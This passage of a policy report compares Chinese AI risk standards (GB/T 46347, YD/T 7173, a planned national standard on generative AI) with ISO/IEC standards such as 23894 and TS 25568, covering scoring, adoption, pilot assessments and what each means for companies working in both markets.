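5. It treats those risks, for example by changing the system or not using it.

Throughout, the organisation consults the people involved, keeps records and checks whether its measures still work.

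ISO/IEC 23894 adds objectives and sources of risk that are specific to AI. For a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, one objective might be fairness, and one source of risk might be training data mostly from younger patients. The document offers only guidance, so it has no score or pass mark.

The European standards bodies adopted the text by publishing an identical version, CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), about a year after the original.

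### A Chinese scoring system

China published the standard GB/T 46347-2025 on 5 October 2025. Assessors use it to judge how well an organisation manages AI risk in six areas: planning, communication, risk assessment, risk treatment, monitoring and review. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), a numerical score places the organisation on a scale from an "initial" to an "optimization" level.

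ChineseStandard.net has posted a translation of the opening pages of this standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The contents list shows that each area has its own assessment criteria, and that planning and risk assessment take up eight of the roughly 14 pages of criteria. An informative (non-binding) annex recommends weights for the scoring, so assessors can probably choose other weights. If they do, two organisations' scores may not be comparable.

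| | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | GB/T 46347-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps organisations manage AI risk | Helps assessors judge how well an organisation manages AI risk |
| Risk process | ISO 31000, applied to AI | Mainly the Chinese version of ISO 31000, with details from ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Result | No score | A score and a capability level |
| Status in the other system | No known Chinese adoption | No international equivalent |

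According to its introduction, GB/T 46347 takes its risk management process mainly from GB/T 24353-2022, an identical adoption of ISO 31000:2018. The drafters added the description of AI risk management from ISO/IEC 23894 and considered risks in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of the cybersecurity committee TC260. They took the definitions of AI and AI systems from China's own vocabulary standard, GB/T 41867-2022.

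The Chinese influence is clearest in the choice of risks. The introduction lists "ideological erosion" as an ethical risk, along with algorithmic discrimination. SESEC's summary also mentions deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that matches their existing interests.

TC260 updates its framework every year, so the national standard may soon be out of date. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. That version appeared a month before GB/T 46347, whose drafters probably worked mainly from version 1.0. TC260 has since published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

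In its December 2025 report, SESEC calls GB/T 46347 "neither an adoption nor a modification" of ISO/IEC 23894. The standard's translated foreword supports this, since it doesn't mention any international standard. SESEC also describes the standard as a way to rate AI products, but the standard's scope clause covers the capabilities of organisations, so a high score would not show that a particular product is safe.

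The scoring idea predates the international guidance in ISO/IEC 23894. The Chinese electronics industry already had an association standard, T/CESA 1193-2022, with the same title as GB/T 46347. In December 2023, SESEC reported that the secretariat of the Chinese AI subcommittee considered the association standard too limited to become a national standard and planned a new draft. GB/T 46347 is thus better understood as the second attempt at a Chinese assessment method than as a rewritten ISO/IEC document.

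This explains why the two texts differ, but not why China hasn't adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as well. An organisation could use the international guidance to manage its risks and the Chinese standard to measure how well it manages them.

### Pilot assessments and a forecast about market access

CESI has announced pilot assessments under GB/T 46347 in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC expects European companies that deal with state-affiliated or large private Chinese enterprises to receive requests for such assessments "in the near future". Although the standard is voluntary, SESEC forecasts that compliance may soon become a condition of market access in practice.

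SESEC bases this forecast on China's established pattern of turning voluntary standards into de facto requirements, but it names no law or buyer that demands an assessment. The pilots are also weak evidence of demand, because CESI is the first-listed drafter of the standard. The forecast is still plausible, because the state encourages the use of voluntary standards in government procurement and a numerical level is easy to put into a tender.

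GB/T 46347 already has a domestic competitor in YD/T 7173-2026, a sector standard that took effect on 1 November 2026 (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies.

The sector standard sets requirements for how organisations manage AI risk and also covers technical protection. Organisations must sort risks into four grades, from low (such as a small financial loss) to severe (such as a shutdown of key business operations). CAICT plans trials in finance and healthcare, so a Chinese bank could face two different risk assessments even if it never does business abroad.

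### The unfinished trustworthiness series

Trustworthiness covers qualities that let people rely on an AI system, such as robustness, fairness and transparency. The main international overview is ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report from 2020. It surveys threats to AI systems, ways to reduce them and methods for assessing qualities such as reliability and safety, but it doesn't set levels of trustworthiness.

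China began with an association standard, T/CESA 1304-2023, *Artificial intelligence — Trustworthiness — Part 1: General rules*. By December 2023 it had an official project for a national standard of the same name. SESEC reported that the drafters would build on the association standard and also refer to documents from SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. TR 24028 comes from that group, so it is a likely source, but SESEC doesn't name it. Since TR 24028 is a survey, it could supply concepts and background but not rules.

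The national standard was still in development in July 2025, and there is no sign as of late 2026 that it has been published. The project has probably exceeded the normal 18-month limit, even with the six-month extension.

Chinese drafters have made more progress on narrower subjects. The trustworthiness working group has published a national standard on evaluating deep learning algorithms, GB/T 45225-2025. It was also developing guidance on trustworthy datasets and on testing the alignment of large language models. In July 2025, SESEC counted 14 trustworthiness standards from the group, although the total seems to include unfinished ones.

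None of this work appears to adopt an ISO/IEC standard. Neither of the two adoptions that SESEC counted in July 2025 concerned bias, robustness or controllability, and there is no sign of a later one that does. The trustworthiness group's plans at the time included monitoring international work and completing a Chinese-led ISO/IEC document on generative AI, but not adopting existing ISO/IEC documents.

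### Two standards for generative AI risk

The Chinese-led document is ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI. China proposed it in SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which names an Alibaba employee as project leader. The proposal argues that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, that ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific controls for it, and that neither standard identifies who should deal with each risk.

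The document's outline, which ISO published under the same title, starts from eight objectives. Some are familiar from older AI systems, such as fairness, privacy and security. Others are new, such as preventing catastrophic harm from AI-generated knowledge, which could, for example, make information about chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain.

The outline then lists the sources of risk at each stage of an AI system's life cycle and assigns responsibility for them. For example, a company that develops a model may find it hard to stop malicious users of someone else's chatbot, so the outline gives the platform or service provider a role. For each objective, organisations assess the consequences and likelihood of failure before they choose controls.

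In December 2025, the Chinese trustworthiness group discussed a proposal for a national standard on the same subject. The proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international document. SESEC reported that they had based their draft on the international framework and wanted to keep the two timetables aligned. But an Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China, because the changes would be too large even for a modified adoption.

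Most of the Chinese experts supported the proposal. Many wanted to publish it urgently, even before the international document, to set early rules and gain a "first-mover advantage".

SESEC doesn't record which specifications the drafters considered unsuitable. One possible example is the outline's requirement that AI-generated content match "mainstream social values". An international document can leave those values undefined, while a Chinese standard might refer to China's own content rules. As a precedent, China developed the three national standards on large models, GB/T 45288, to support its regulations on synthetic media and generative AI.

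Neither document seems close to publication:

- **International:** SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. According to the catalogue entry, ISO/IEC (2026), the committee draft stage began only on 8 May 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as SAC had planned, publication would slip to about October 2027. On 24 November 2026, 市场监管总局, China's market regulator, still called the document a proposal.
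- **Chinese:** There is no sign that SAC had approved the national project by late 2026, almost a year after experts called for urgent publication.

### Documents that China led but hasn't adopted

Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents by December 2025, according to SESEC:

- ISO/IEC TR 24372:2021, on computational approaches to AI
- ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, on measuring how well machine learning systems classify data
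- ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024, on processes for ensuring data quality
- ISO/IEC 5392:2024, on the architecture of knowledge engineering systems
- ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, on the controllability of automated AI systems
- ISO/IEC TR 17903:2024, on computing devices for machine learning

China had adopted none of these Chinese-led documents by July 2025, and there is no sign that it has adopted any since. Five more were in development, including TS 25568.

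Europe may have adopted one of the six standards sooner than China. In November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (市场监管总局) announced that the European Union had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on AI data quality. This is probably ISO/IEC 5259-4, since it is the only one of the six that deals with data quality.

These cases weaken the idea that China writes its own standards because foreigners control the international ones. Leading a project doesn't let a country dictate the text, since other members comment and vote on it. But Chinese experts had considerable influence over all six documents, and China still didn't adopt them as national standards.

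### How strong are the reasons?

The best argument for China writing its own standards is that they can fit local rules. Chinese standards often support particular regulations, and international guidance can't cover every country's rules. China also has an industrial motive for developing its own assessment method. At the December 2025 meetings, a CESI official said that China had long relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, and was moving towards a system that supplies all of these domestically.

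But China doesn't always need a new standard to meet local needs. GB/T 45081 keeps the ISO/IEC text intact and leaves Chinese legal requirements to other documents. China could do the same with TS 25568, or publish a modified adoption if it kept most of the content. The Alibaba Cloud drafters ruled out both options before the international text was finished, while they could still influence it.

Speed is a weaker argument for China writing its own standards. GB/T 46347 came out almost 32 months after ISO/IEC 23894, while the identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over 11 months. Writing a new standard could still be faster if the international one is years away, as the experts hoped with generative AI, but so far that hasn't happened.

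**Early influence** is harder to judge. A published Chinese standard would give Chinese experts a tested text to promote abroad, and the working group on international standards wants to turn more Chinese standards into international ones. China has also put much more effort into international work. 市场监管总局 counted 155 expert registrations at SC 42 in November 2026, compared with 106 reported by SESEC in July 2025. But if China publishes rules that differ from an international document it is leading the work on, other countries may wonder why they should adopt that document.

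The burden falls mainly on companies that work in several markets, which may need one set of evidence for a Chinese capability level and another for European rules. Customers can't easily compare a Chinese score with anything elsewhere, because ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't produce a score. And since GB/T 46347 isn't a declared adoption, its drafters didn't have to list where it departs from the international text, so companies have to find the differences themselves.

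SESEC is more optimistic about the extra work. It argues that the shared risk process lets companies build a single system for both China and Europe, and that those already preparing for the EU's AI Act may find "significant overlap" in how they identify, analyse and monitor risks. This is reasonable for the underlying work, since a company can, for example, keep one list of risks and one monitoring process. It would still need separate assessments, because the Chinese standard rates organisations, while SESEC describes the European obligations as applying to products.

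Chinese companies have the same problem in reverse. At a CESI meeting in April 2026, company representatives and officials discussed gaps in international alignment as an obstacle to expansion abroad. An official at the market regulator said in November that China wanted its domestic and international standards to be compatible (王, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). For AI risk, a clause-by-clause comparison of GB/T 46347 and ISO/IEC 23894 would help companies on both sides. It would take little work and wouldn't require China to change either text.
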